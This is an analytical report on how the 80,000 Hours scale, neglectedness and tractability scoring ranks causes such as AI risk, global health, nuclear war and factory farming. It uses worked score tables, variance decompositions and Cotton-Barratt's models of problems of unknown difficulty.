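# How far estimates of scale decide cause rankings, and what this means for AI risk

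## How causes are scored, and the claim that scale decides the ranking

Cause prioritisation compares whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), to find where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good. It is most common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to help others as much as possible. For some problems the comparison is fairly direct, because trials have measured how much illness a treatment prevents and the treatment has a price. For many others no such figures exist. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists political advocacy and original research among the fields where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard. The usual solution is to split the question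 into importance (or scale), tractability and neglectedness, estimate each roughly, and multiply the estimates. The method is often called ITN, after their initials.

Rankings of this kind now steer careers and donations towards AI. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* places risks from advanced AI, such as loss of control over autonomous systems, among the highest, and the organisation has kept AI and catastrophic pandemics at the top of its list since 2016. Critics reply that scale almost alone determines such rankings, and that estimates of scale reflect the ranker's values more than evidence that the problem can be solved. Whether they are right depends on the details of the method.

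### Three ratios and their product

Scale is how much better the world would be if a problem were completely solved, or, as a ratio, the good done per share of the problem solved. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* illustrates it with a measurement by David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist. After a BBC journalist urged Britons to save energy by unplugging their phone chargers, MacKay metered a handful of chargers and calculated that the country would save at most 0.01% of its energy if nobody ever left one plugged in again. A campaign that solved a tenth of the charger problem would achieve next to nothing, while one that persuaded a tenth of the public to insulate their homes would achieve a good deal.

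Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of a problem solved per proportional increase in resources, conventionally a doubling. According to 80,000 Hours, ageing, for example, underlies almost two thirds of the world's ill health and very few institutes try to prevent it, but many scientists think it is very hard to solve, which counts heavily against working on it now.

Neglectedness is the proportional increase in resources that one extra dollar brings, which equals one divided by current resources. In a field with annual spending of $10 million, for example, an extra dollar adds one ten-millionth. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, which makes factory farming more than 1,000 times as neglected.

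Multiplied together, the ratios give the quantity that the donor wanted in the first place:

(good done ÷ share solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The share solved and the proportional increase each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, and the identity holds whatever numbers go in. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* says the framework "is in fact an equation", although it looks like a list of criteria and very few people try to solve it.

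Using the effect of a doubling to estimate the effect of one more dollar requires an assumption about how returns diminish, because a dollar is far less than a doubling. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. If a doubling solves a share S and the field now has z dollars, one more dollar solves S ÷ (z × ln 2), or about 1.44 times the S ÷ z that plain multiplication gives. This factor is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns, so it cancels when we compare them.

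How a problem is defined can be a larger source of error. "Malaria" will tend to rank above "global health" because it is one of the more promising parts of global health, so anyone who wants a cause to look pressing can define it narrowly. Scale and neglectedness must also refer to the same problem. Someone who counts all the harm of ageing but only the spending of a few anti-ageing institutes has left out the biomedical research that helps indirectly. 80,000 Hours accepts that omission and corrects for it in the solvability score, because doubling direct effort solves less of a problem when most of the useful effort is indirect.

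### Units for scale

Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year of life with a serious illness counts as a fraction of one. In the 2013 data that 80,000 Hours uses, cancer accounts for 8% of the world's ill health, measured in QALYs, and malaria for 2.7%, so cancer is about three times as large a problem.

A yearly count of QALYs misses effects that last for centuries, so for those 80,000 Hours looks at existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future value. It asks readers to compare a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. Extinction is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but far worse if the people who would have lived later count too, because it prevents all of them from being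 born.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future, including those later people, should weigh heavily, or most, in what we do now. The argument for it relies on how many future generations there could be. At one generation per century, a hundred million years of habitable Earth would hold a million generations. 80,000 Hours calls these figures oversimplified, but even after large corrections, a problem that affects all future generations can be far larger than one that affects only the living. 80,000 Hours says it takes a longtermist perspective when it judges scale, and invites readers with other values to use the framework with a different definition of scale.

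### From ratios to points

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, with two points for every tenfold increase, because problems can differ by hundreds or thousands of times. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The main columns of the rubric are as follows.

| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk | Scale: QALYs saved per year | Neglectedness: direct spending per year | Solvability: share solved by a doubling |
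|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – | – |
| 14 | 1% | 1 billion | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | 100 million | $100,000 or less | – |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 million | $1 million | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.0000001% | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |

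The full rubric also has yardsticks for world output and for the incomes of the poorest two billion people. A problem that matters on several yardsticks gets the highest of its scores. Each row implies exchange rates between the yardsticks, for instance between extinction risk and QALYs, which 80,000 Hours describes as its own judgement calls.

Scale is scored from 0 to 16, neglectedness from 0 to 12 and solvability from 0 to 8. The rubric therefore allows differences of up to eight factors of ten in scale, six in neglectedness and four in solvability. In practice, neglectedness scores usually stop at 10, because 80,000 Hours assumes that any problem attracts at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. These ranges limit the possible scores, but they don't determine the outcome of a ranking, because the problems that people actually compare may fall within a small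 part of any range.

A hypothetical waterborne fever causes the loss of a million QALYs a year worldwide. Ending it would save them all, so it gets 8 points for scale. Governments and charities together spend $10 million a year on it, which gives 8 points for neglectedness. Specialists expect that $20 million a year would reduce the burden by a tenth, which gives 6 points for solvability and a total of 22. The solvability score would be the same if they instead expected a 10% chance of a vaccine that ended the disease, because the rubric uses expected values.

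At $100 per QALY, an extra $10 million saves 100,000 QALYs. The rubric treats $10 million as equivalent to 100 full-time staff, so each extra worker saves 1,000 QALYs a year. In 80,000 Hours' table for converting total scores into results, a score of 20 means 100 QALYs a year per extra person and a score of 24 means 10,000. A score of 22 is midway between them on the logarithmic scale, so it means 1,000, which matches the direct calculation.

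The same sum works for any problem measured in QALYs. Write Q for the QALYs at stake each year, s for the share that a doubling would solve and z for annual spending in dollars. Scale is then 2 log₁₀ Q − 4, solvability is 8 + 2 log₁₀ s, and neglectedness is 22 − 2 log₁₀ z. They add up to

total score = 26 + 2 log₁₀ (Q × s ÷ z)

and Q × s ÷ z is simply the number of QALYs per dollar. For the fever that number is 0.01, its logarithm is −2, and the total is again 22. The formula treats the three factors alike. If the fever were ten times as harmful, or had a tenth of the funding, its total would rise by the same two points.

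80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in the order of two problems when their total scores are at least four points apart, a factor of 100, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call. It also does not believe the real differences between problems are as large as the biggest gaps in the scores, partly because a very high score may come from an unnoticed mistake. In its 2016 scores, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, AI risk came out over a thousand times more promising than health in the developing world, and the framework can produce 10,000-fold differences.

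### Where the method came from

The method started as a set of informal criteria. 80,000 Hours credits the first version to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The funder's current statement of its criteria, *Strategic Cause Selection*, draws on a 2012 article of the same name.

The algebra comes from Cotton-Barratt (2014), *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, wanted to value research on problems when nobody knows how hard they are. In the simplest version of his model, z dollars have gone into a problem so far, and one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k ÷ z, where k is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the dollar is worth k × B ÷ z. He noticed that these terms match the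 informal criteria, though he had not set out to reproduce them. B corresponds to scale, 1 ÷ z to neglectedness, and k to tractability, which until then had no clear numerical meaning. He tried the model on nuclear fusion, assuming $5 billion of annual spending, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion, and an even chance of success by the time cumulative spending had grown a hundredfold. A variant of the formula then gave $22 of benefit per dollar. In the same series of essays, he argued that the expected benefits of such work often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources, which is why a doubling is a convenient unit.

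80,000 Hours and staff of the Future of Humanity Institute developed the criteria into a scoring system, which Effective Altruism Concepts says was first presented in 2016. The rubric is still online, but 80,000 Hours warns that the article and its yardsticks are "not fully up-to-date with our latest thinking", although it stands by the broad ideas. It no longer gives numerical scores to the problems on its list. In the forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, Arden, the organisation's website director, said that the estimates behind the scores had not really been "driving our views" and had suggested a misleading precision. The list now comes from surveys of staff and advisers, internal debate and her own final judgement, though she said the ITN framework still substantially drives it. An analysis of the old scores can therefore show how the model behaves,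 but it cannot fully explain why a problem ranks where it does on today's list.

### The claim, taken in two steps

The complaint is that scale decides the ranking and that values decide scale. The first claim is arithmetical and the second interpretive, and either could be true while the other is false.

The arithmetical step is the claim that differences in scale account for nearly all the differences in a ranking. This report calls that condition scale dominance. In the identity, a tenfold difference in any factor has the same effect on the score, so scale dominance holds only if problems differ much more in scale than in anything else that affects their order. There are reasonable grounds to expect that tractability, at least, varies within a narrow range. Cotton-Barratt remarked that tractability "may matter less than the other two factors", and *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability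 range (under certain assumptions)* treats a 300-fold difference in scale as common but a 100-fold difference in tractability as a very strong claim.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, OmariZi asked why 80,000 Hours placed AI above factory farming when its summaries seemed to give the two problems comparable marks. Ben, replying on behalf of 80,000 Hours, put the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at something like 10%. Funding was around $100 million a year, and doubling the effort would reduce the most serious risks by around 1%. Ending factory farming would raise the expected value of the future by between 0.01% and 0.1%, current spending was $10 million to $100 million a year, and progress also seemed "moderately tractable". Ben concluded that the two problems were similar in neglectedness and solvability, but that AI was 100 to 1,000 times larger in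 scale. On the rubric, that gives AI a lead of four to six points. Factory farming could recover at most two of those through its smaller budget, so scale decides the ranking for this pair.

One pair does not establish a pattern, and a narrow spread in tractability is not enough to show that scale decides the ranking, because neglectedness also varies enormously. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* argues that some issues are over 100 times bigger than others and some over 100 times more neglected, and that differences in tractability do not seem to offset this. If so, neglectedness affects the ranking as much as scale does. The article adds that the most important issues often seem to be the most neglected too, in which case both factors favor the same issues and it is hard to attribute the ranking to either one.

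A ranker can also favour scale on purpose. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has come to put "significantly more weight on importance" relative to the other factors, and somewhat less on tractability, which it found difficult to assess over the medium term. It cites its early grants to campaigners for more housing, a cause that looked intractable but later won major reforms in New York and California. This choice reflects how far it trusts the estimates, and gives scale more influence than simply multiplying the factors would.

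The interpretive step is the claim that scale estimates express values, so a ranking set by scale does too. Some support for this comes from 80,000 Hours itself, which judges scale from a longtermist perspective and concedes that the trade-offs between its yardsticks are very sensitive to value judgements. But a scale estimate also includes factual claims. The 10% in Ben's summary is a prediction, and people who share all his values could still think it much too high.

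The arithmetical step can hold without the interpretive one. Suppose cancer and malaria received equal funding and responded to it equally well. Scale alone would then put cancer first, because it causes more illness and death, and people with very different outlooks can accept that count. The reverse might happen with factory farming and global health. How much a hen's suffering matters is a moral question, so any comparison of their scale depends on values. But their funding differs by a factor of more than a thousand, so two people who disagreed by a factor of ten about hens could easily rank the two causes in the same order.

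The critics need both steps to argue against AI risk, and they usually add that its high rank is no evidence that anyone can solve the problem. They are right on this last point, because a cause can score highly overall without scoring highly on every factor. AI's estimated 1% reduction in risk per doubling of effort earns only 4 of the 8 points for solvability. That estimate still affects its total, however. If a doubling of effort removed 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%, AI would lose four points, the same as if its scale were cut a hundredfold. *ITN 201* warns against calling for more investment in a cause merely because it is neglected and its tractability is assumed to lie in the usual narrow range, since there may be hard limits to the work that people can currently do on it.

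## Measuring how much of a ranking comes from scale

Anyone who has the scores behind a ranking can check whether scale decides it, but "decides" can mean different things. Scale might account for most of the differences between the totals even if the order would be the same without it. It might also explain why AI risk outranks one problem but have little to do with why it outranks another. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours expects the most pressing problems to do well on every factor "or excel dramatically on one", which allows for different patterns. Three simple tests can distinguish these cases.

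### The tests on a small example

Consider three invented causes, scored on the logarithmic rubric, where two points stand for a factor of ten.

| Cause | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | 3 | 25 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

The share of the spread is the part of the variance in total scores that one factor accounts for. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Covariance extends the idea to two sets of numbers: multiply each cause's distance from the mean on one by its distance from the mean on the other, and average the products. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. For scale, the formula is

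share of the spread = covariance of scale with the total ÷ variance of the total

In the example the mean total is 20, so A is 5 above it, B is 2 below and C is 3 below. The squares of these distances add up to 38. The mean scale score is 10, so A is 4 above it, B is at the mean and C is 4 below. Multiplying each scale distance by the matching total distance gives 20, 0 and 12, which add up to 32, so scale's share is 32 ÷ 38, or 84%. (Using averages instead of sums would give the same share, because both sums would be divided by three.) The same steps give 37% for neglectedness and −21% for tractability. The shares always add up to 100%, because a cause's distance from the mean total is the sum of its distances on the three factors.

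A share can be negative. In the example, the most tractable cause has the lowest total, so differences in tractability bring the totals closer together. When two factors rise and fall together, the formula splits the effect of their joint movement equally between them. This equal split is a convention, and it matters when the joint movement is large.

The equal-scale test gives every cause the same scale score and adds up the other scores. A and C then have 11 points each and B has 8, so C moves from last place to a tie for first. Repeating the test with the other factors shows whether the order depends as much on them. In this example, the order is still A, B, C with equal neglectedness or with equal tractability.

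We can explain why one cause ranks above another by splitting the gap between their scores by factor. A leads C by 8 points, made up of +8 for scale, +2 for neglectedness and −2 for tractability, so scale accounts for the whole gap. A leads B by 7 points, made up of +4 for scale, +4 for neglectedness and −1 for tractability, so scale and neglectedness contribute equally.

If scale accounts for nearly all the differences in a ranking, its share of the spread should be close to 100%. The equal-scale test checks the narrower claim that AI risk would lose its place without its scale score, which could be true even if scale's share were modest. Very small changes, such as a reversal by one point, mean little in either case because 80,000 Hours treats even a three-point margin as a close call.

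All of these tests use the scores as they are, including any errors. 80,000 Hours says that solvability, its name for tractability, is typically the hardest factor to score because it requires a forecast, while the other factors mostly describe things that already exist. Scorers who don't know how tractable a problem is may well give it a middling score. If that happens often, tractability will seem to vary less than it does, and scale's share will come out too high. The organisation also doubts that problems differ as much as its scores imply, but shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves each factor's share unchanged. The shares would change only if someone shrank the scores for the least reliable factor more than the others.

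### What the rubric's ranges imply

When no list of scores is available, the rubric's ranges give a first guess at each factor's share of the variance. 80,000 Hours allows scale to vary by eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), neglectedness by six and tractability by four. If real problems are spread evenly over each range and the factors are independent, each factor's variance is the square of its range divided by 12. The shares are therefore in the ratio 64 to 36 to 16, which gives scale 55%, neglectedness 31% and tractability 14%.

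Scale accounts for little more than half of the spread, even though squaring favours the widest range. If scale ranged over 20 orders of magnitude and the other ranges were unchanged, its share would be 400 ÷ 452, or about 88%. Reaching 90% would take nearly 22 orders of magnitude. Someone who gave full value to every life that might ever be lived could perhaps arrive at a range that wide, but the rubric's range for scale is only eight orders of magnitude. The rubric's ranges alone cannot support the claim that scale decides a ranking almost entirely.

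Scale accounts for more of the spread if the other factors use only part of the range the rubric allows. Neglectedness scores usually stop at 10 instead of 12, which raises scale's share to 61%. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, which announced a revision of the scoring system, gives 1% per doubling as an example of slow progress. If no problem on a list were less tractable than that, tractability would cover only two orders of magnitude, and scale's share would rise further, to 69%. Even then, scale would have to range over 16 orders of magnitude, twice what the rubric permits, for its share to reach 90%.

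Neglectedness seems to use most of its range. 80,000 Hours says in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) that only dozens of people work full time on the moral status of digital minds or on the welfare of invertebrates, while climate change receives over a trillion dollars a year. On the rubric, a few dozen staff score about 9 points for neglectedness. A trillion dollars is off the bottom of the table and would score −2 if we extended it. The difference is 11 points, or five and a half orders of magnitude, on one organisation's list. The article adds that some problems it leaves out, such as education in wealthy countries, have even more resources, so including them would give neglectedness still more influence.

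The calculation is only a first guess. If every problem on a list had a scale score between 14 and 16, scale would account for very little of the ranking, however wide a range the rubric allowed. Real factors are also not independent, and a published list from 2014 shows how much that can matter.

### The 2014 list

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* rated eleven causes on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness", an earlier name for neglectedness. AI risk did not yet have its own entry and came under global catastrophic risks, along with asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The table lists the causes in their published order, with two columns of sums added.

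| Cause | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness | Total | Total without importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritisation research | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Global catastrophic risks | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 7 |
| Research policy and infrastructure | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
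| Improving decision making | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Immigration reform | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Geoengineering research | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Biomedical research | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Developing world economic empowerment | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

In these ratings, a 5 means "very high" relative to the other causes, a 3 means average and a 1 means low. They are not log scores, and 80,000 Hours warned that the numbers "do not correspond to any scale". The step from 2 to 3 could stand for a factor of two in one column and a factor of ten in another. Adding the columns treats every step as equal, which 80,000 Hours did not assume. It also ranked research policy above factory farming and global health, even though their totals are slightly higher. The results below therefore describe the pattern of the ratings but can't show how much better one cause is than another.

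With that caveat, importance (scale) accounts for 41% of the spread, tractability for 17% and uncrowdedness (neglectedness) for 42%. Scale's share on this list is far too small to support the critics' claim.

The method of the previous section would have given each factor a third of the spread, because all three columns run from 2 to 5. Their individual variances aren't very different either. Tractability gets a small share mainly because it does not move with the other two, whereas importance and uncrowdedness tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.66 (where 1 would be perfect agreement). About a third of the variance in the totals comes from this joint movement, and the formula gives half of it to each. We can't tell from the ratings how it should be divided. Importance would have 58% of the spread if we credited all the joint movement to importance, and 24% if we credited it all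 to uncrowdedness.

The result also depends heavily on the top two entries, prioritisation research and promoting effective altruism, which have identical ratings and score three points higher than any other cause. Both are unusual in aiming to direct money and talent towards other causes, and 80,000 Hours admitted that it might be biased in their favour because it did such work itself. Without them, importance falls to 14% of the spread, uncrowdedness rises to 68% and tractability is at 18%. Among the nine remaining causes, the more important ones tend to be less tractable, so the two factors largely offset each other. This may be partly because 80,000 Hours chose causes that looked promising overall, and a cause that is weak on one factor gets onto such a list only if it is strong on another.

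Importance has even less influence on the order of the causes. If every cause had the same importance rating, the top two and the bottom one would keep their places. Global catastrophic risks would fall from third to joint fifth, behind factory farming and global health. Of the 50 pairs of causes with different totals, only three would swap places. Equal uncrowdedness ratings would reverse five pairs, and equal tractability ratings seven. Tractability has the largest effect on the order, despite accounting for the smallest share of the spread, because the causes in the middle of the list are within about a point of each other and a difference in tractability is enough to reorder them. Importance and uncrowdedness create the big gaps at the top, which a change in one factor does not close.

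Global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI risk, scored one point higher than global health overall. It led by two points on importance and two on uncrowdedness, but trailed by three on tractability. Removing either lead would have put it one point behind, so either could be called decisive. The organisation named tractability as the cause's main weakness, citing "a huge amount of uncertainty" about which interventions would reduce the risks.

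### AI risk and global health

A few years later, 80,000 Hours was publishing scores on the logarithmic rubric, which suit these tests much better. The blog post *Best problems to work on?* plots them in three dimensions, with colour showing the totals, but does not list the numbers. The full 2017 table no longer seems to be on the organisation's site, so it isn't possible to run all three tests on the complete list. But the scores for AI are still available in a 2017 profile by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, republished on the website American Security Today.

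Wiblin gave AI risk a total of 27 points. It got 15 of 16 for scale, based on an estimated 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe within 100 years. It got 8 of 12 for neglectedness, based on $10 million of annual funding, and 4 of 8 for solvability, because he expected doubling the effort to reduce the risk by around 1%.

80,000 Hours' *Global health* gives enough figures to reconstruct a score for the other side of the comparison. Easily preventable diseases in the least developed countries and India cause between 200 million and 500 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) a year. A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, so preventing one is roughly equivalent to gaining a QALY. The midpoint of the range scores 13 points for scale. Spending is about $300 billion a year, which would score −1 for neglectedness if the rubric went that low.

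The profile calls the problem "highly tractable" without giving a number, but its prices can be used to estimate one. Proven treatments can usually provide an extra year of healthy life for under $1,000. At $1,000, the formula that converts QALYs per dollar into points gives health a total of 20. Subtracting 13 for scale and −1 for neglectedness leaves 8 for solvability, the highest score on the rubric. That score is probably too high, since it implies that another $300 billion a year could be spent at the same price and would nearly eliminate the problem.

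| Factor | AI risk (2017) | Global health | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 | 13 | +2 |
| Neglectedness | 8 | −1 | +9 |
| Solvability | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Total | 27 | 20 | +7 |

A seven-point lead implies that AI risk is about 3,000 times as promising. This is consistent with Effective Altruism Concepts, which reports a lead of over 1,000 times for the 2016 scores.

Neglectedness alone accounts for more than the whole gap, so the order of these two problems, once the highest and lowest on the list, depended much more on their budgets than on their scale. If the two had equal scale, AI risk would still lead by five points, which 80,000 Hours would regard as a fairly reliable difference. If they were equally neglected, global health would lead by two. Assuming a lower solvability for global health widens AI risk's lead but doesn't make scale any more important to that lead.

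Scale plays a modest role here partly because the 80,000 Hours rubric treats a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk as equal to a billion QALYs a year. Someone who thought extinction a thousand times worse than that would add six points to AI's scale score. The lead would then be 13 points, and scale would account for eight of them.

The contribution of scale also depends on the date of the estimates, because funding for AI safety has grown since 2017. The later figures that Ben of 80,000 Hours quoted in his reply to OmariZi give AI risk 16 points for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability, a total of 26. 80,000 Hours now estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which also scores 6 for neglectedness on the rubric. With these scores, AI risk leads global health by 6 points, with neglectedness adding 7, scale adding 3 and solvability subtracting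 4.

### AI risk and nuclear war

Nuclear war, like AI, could end civilisation. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* estimates the existential risk from nuclear war over the next 100 years at around 0.01%, which scores 10 points for scale. Quality-adjusted spending is around $1 billion a year, which scores 4 for neglectedness. The profile draws on estimates from 2024, so the later figures for AI risk are the fairer comparison. On those figures, AI risk scores six points higher for scale and two points higher for neglectedness.

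The profile describes nuclear security as "somewhat tractable". If that means the same 1% per doubling as for AI, the total gap would be eight points, and scale would account for three quarters of it. The scale of both problems is measured by cuts in extinction risk, so the value we place on humanity's future cancels out. The scale gap therefore comes from the difference between a 10% and a 0.01% probability.

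Without the difference in scale, AI risk would lead by only two points. Nuclear war would then rank higher if doubling the effort could remove more than a tenth of the nuclear risk. With the actual scores, nuclear war would stay behind even at the maximum solvability score, which assumes that doubling the effort would end the threat altogether. It would gain four points on AI risk and still be four behind. Critics have this kind of comparison in mind when they say that scale decides the ranking.

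AI's lead over nuclear war on scale depends on the estimate of nuclear risk. The profile cites estimates of existential risk from nuclear war that range from 0.005% to 1%. At 1%, nuclear war would score 14 on scale, and AI's lead there would shrink to two points, no larger than its lead on neglectedness. With Wiblin's 2017 scores for AI instead of the later ones, scale would contribute five points and neglectedness four. The neglectedness score for nuclear war is also disputable, because philanthropists provide only about $30 million of the annual spending. A donor interested in the work that governments don't fund might score the neglectedness of that work at 7, one point above AI risk, but would then have to count only the part of the nuclear risk that such work can affect.

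Nuclear war could also do great harm without causing extinction. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at 20–50% and thinks a large one could kill billions. Suppose the chance is 35%, and one in ten such wars would kill a billion people who would each have had 30 more healthy years. The expected loss is then about 10 million healthy years for each year of the century, which scores 10 points, the same as the existential risk. Only the higher score counts, so including these deaths wouldn't change nuclear war's score. A higher chance of a very large war would raise it.

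80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* estimates quality-adjusted spending on catastrophic pandemics at roughly $1 billion a year, the same as for nuclear war. Yet 80,000 Hours has kept pandemics among its top problems, while it considers nuclear war less pressing than its highest priorities. Neglectedness, as the rubric measures it, cannot explain this difference, which must therefore come from scale, solvability or considerations outside the model.

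### Five problems together

Estimating how much of a whole ranking comes from scale requires comparing more than two problems at once, and the profiles contain enough figures for a rough table of five. Besides the problems already discussed, the table includes factory farming, using the figures from Ben's reply, and restrictions on building in major American cities, using 80,000 Hours' *Land use reform*. Removing these restrictions would add something like $100 billion to economic output, which scores 8 for scale. People probably spend at least $100 million a year trying to remove them, which scores 6 for neglectedness.

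Only AI risk has a published figure for solvability. The score for global health comes from the price of treatments, as above. The scores in brackets assume the other three problems are exactly as solvable as AI risk.

| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 16 | 6 | 4 | 26 |
| Factory farming | 11 | 7 | (4) | 22 |
| Global health | 13 | −1 | 8 | 20 |
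| Nuclear war | 10 | 4 | (4) | 18 |
| Land use reform | 8 | 6 | (4) | 18 |

On these numbers, scale accounts for 79% of the spread, neglectedness for 28% and solvability for −7%. If all five problems had equal scale, factory farming would rank first, one point ahead of AI risk and land use reform, which would tie. These numbers support the critics' claim much more strongly than the 2014 list does, though 79% is still not "nearly all". Part of that 79% is due to AI risk itself, since scale's share among the other four problems is 64%.

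Solvability affects this result more than its own share suggests. Without it, scale would account for 47% of the spread and neglectedness for 53%, so an analysis that left it out would underestimate how much scale matters. The difference is due to global health, which is by far the most crowded and the most solvable of the five problems. Its low neglectedness score and high solvability score largely cancel, so neglectedness and solvability together come to between 7 and 11 points for every problem, while scale ranges from 8 to 16.

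Three of the five solvability scores are assumptions, however, and scale's share is sensitive to them. Raising or lowering any one of the three by two points (a factor of ten), or lowering the health score by two points, gives a share between 64% and 88%. 80,000 Hours calls AI risk and factory farming "moderately tractable" and nuclear security "somewhat tractable", and phrases like these could easily cover a tenfold difference.

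## Checking whether tractability really varies so little

The five-problem table reuses AI risk's solvability score for factory farming, nuclear war and land use reform. This does little harm if most problems are about equally tractable, but it could make the table useless if tractability often differs a thousandfold. In a 2022 forum post, *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Thomas Kwa argued that the differences are usually modest.

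### Kwa's argument

Kwa argues that a hundredfold difference in tractability is a very strong claim, starting from a baseline problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. If a problem were ten times as tractable, a single doubling would be practically certain to solve it. Tractability cannot go higher, because nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem, and Kwa thinks opportunities this good are rare among problems of reasonable scale and neglectedness.

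A problem ten times less tractable than the baseline has only a 1% chance of being solved with each doubling of resources. Anyone who rates a problem this low must believe that ten doublings, or about a thousand times the current resources, would give only about a 10% chance of solving it. Kwa doubts that this is true of most problems that have a solution. He thinks that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have far more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture in mathematics. He cites Elon Musk's view that three launches a day of the Starship rocket would be enough for a Mars colony, which was less than a thousand times the launch capacity at the time.

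Most problems would then lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, a difference of four points on the 80,000 Hours rubric, or half its range for solvability. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives much the same range, with 10–100% per doubling where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow.

The upper limit follows from the definition of tractability, but the lower limit rests on an intuition about what a thousandfold increase in spending would achieve, and that intuition is more reliable for some fields than for others. The world spends $300 billion on global health, and a thousand times that is more than the world produces in a year, so we can hardly imagine what it would achieve. A field that spends $100,000 would have $100 million after the same increase, which might not be enough for a one-in-ten chance of solving a hard scientific problem.

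### The model beneath the argument

An earlier model by Cotton-Barratt, in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, gives the lower limit a firmer basis. The essay is the first in his series on prioritising research. He assumes that every problem has a difficulty D, the total resources needed to solve it, and that anything less achieves nothing. For problems such as nuclear fusion or an unproved conjecture, we may not even know D's order of magnitude. He suggests, as a rough test for this kind of ignorance, that there should be no tenfold range, from X to 10X, that we are more than 30% confident contains D.

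In such cases Cotton-Barratt approximates our beliefs with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten within the plausible range the same probability. He concedes that real beliefs are never exactly like this, but in his example the approximation is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central part of the range. If the plausible difficulties run from x to y, then

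chance of success by the time total resources reach z = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

Suppose a field has now spent z without success. D must be larger than z, so the plausible range runs from z to y, and the next doubling covers the part of it between z and 2z. If y is k orders of magnitude above z, then

chance that the next doubling succeeds = ln 2 ÷ ln(y ÷ z) = 0.30 ÷ k

With k = 3, the next doubling has a 10% chance of success, which is Kwa's baseline. For the chance to fall to 1%, k would have to be 30, an absurdly wide range of 30 orders of magnitude. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a field that has spent $1 million is only eight orders of magnitude below one year of world output and eleven below a thousand years. Even with k = 11, the next doubling has a 2.7% chance of success.

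The test for ignorance also sets an upper limit on tractability. If no factor of ten can have more than 30% of the probability, k must be at least 3.3, and the next doubling has at most a 9% chance of solving the problem. Someone who is sure that a problem has an affordable solution, but has no idea how hard it is, should therefore put its tractability between about 3% and 9%, a much narrower range than Kwa's. Larger differences must come from knowledge about a problem or from doubts about whether it has a solution.

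In his later essay on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt multiplies the logarithmic term by p, the probability that spending up to y would solve the problem at all, and by an adjustment for whether success is plausible at today's level of spending. The logarithmic term seldom changes the result by more than about a factor of ten, but the other two can make tractability arbitrarily low. For example, p is close to zero for building a perpetual motion machine. Sending people to other stars may be possible, but another doubling of today's effort has almost no chance of achieving it. On the rubric, a problem with k = 3 would score 6 for solvability if a solution were certain to exist, and 0 if the chance of one were 1 in 1,000.

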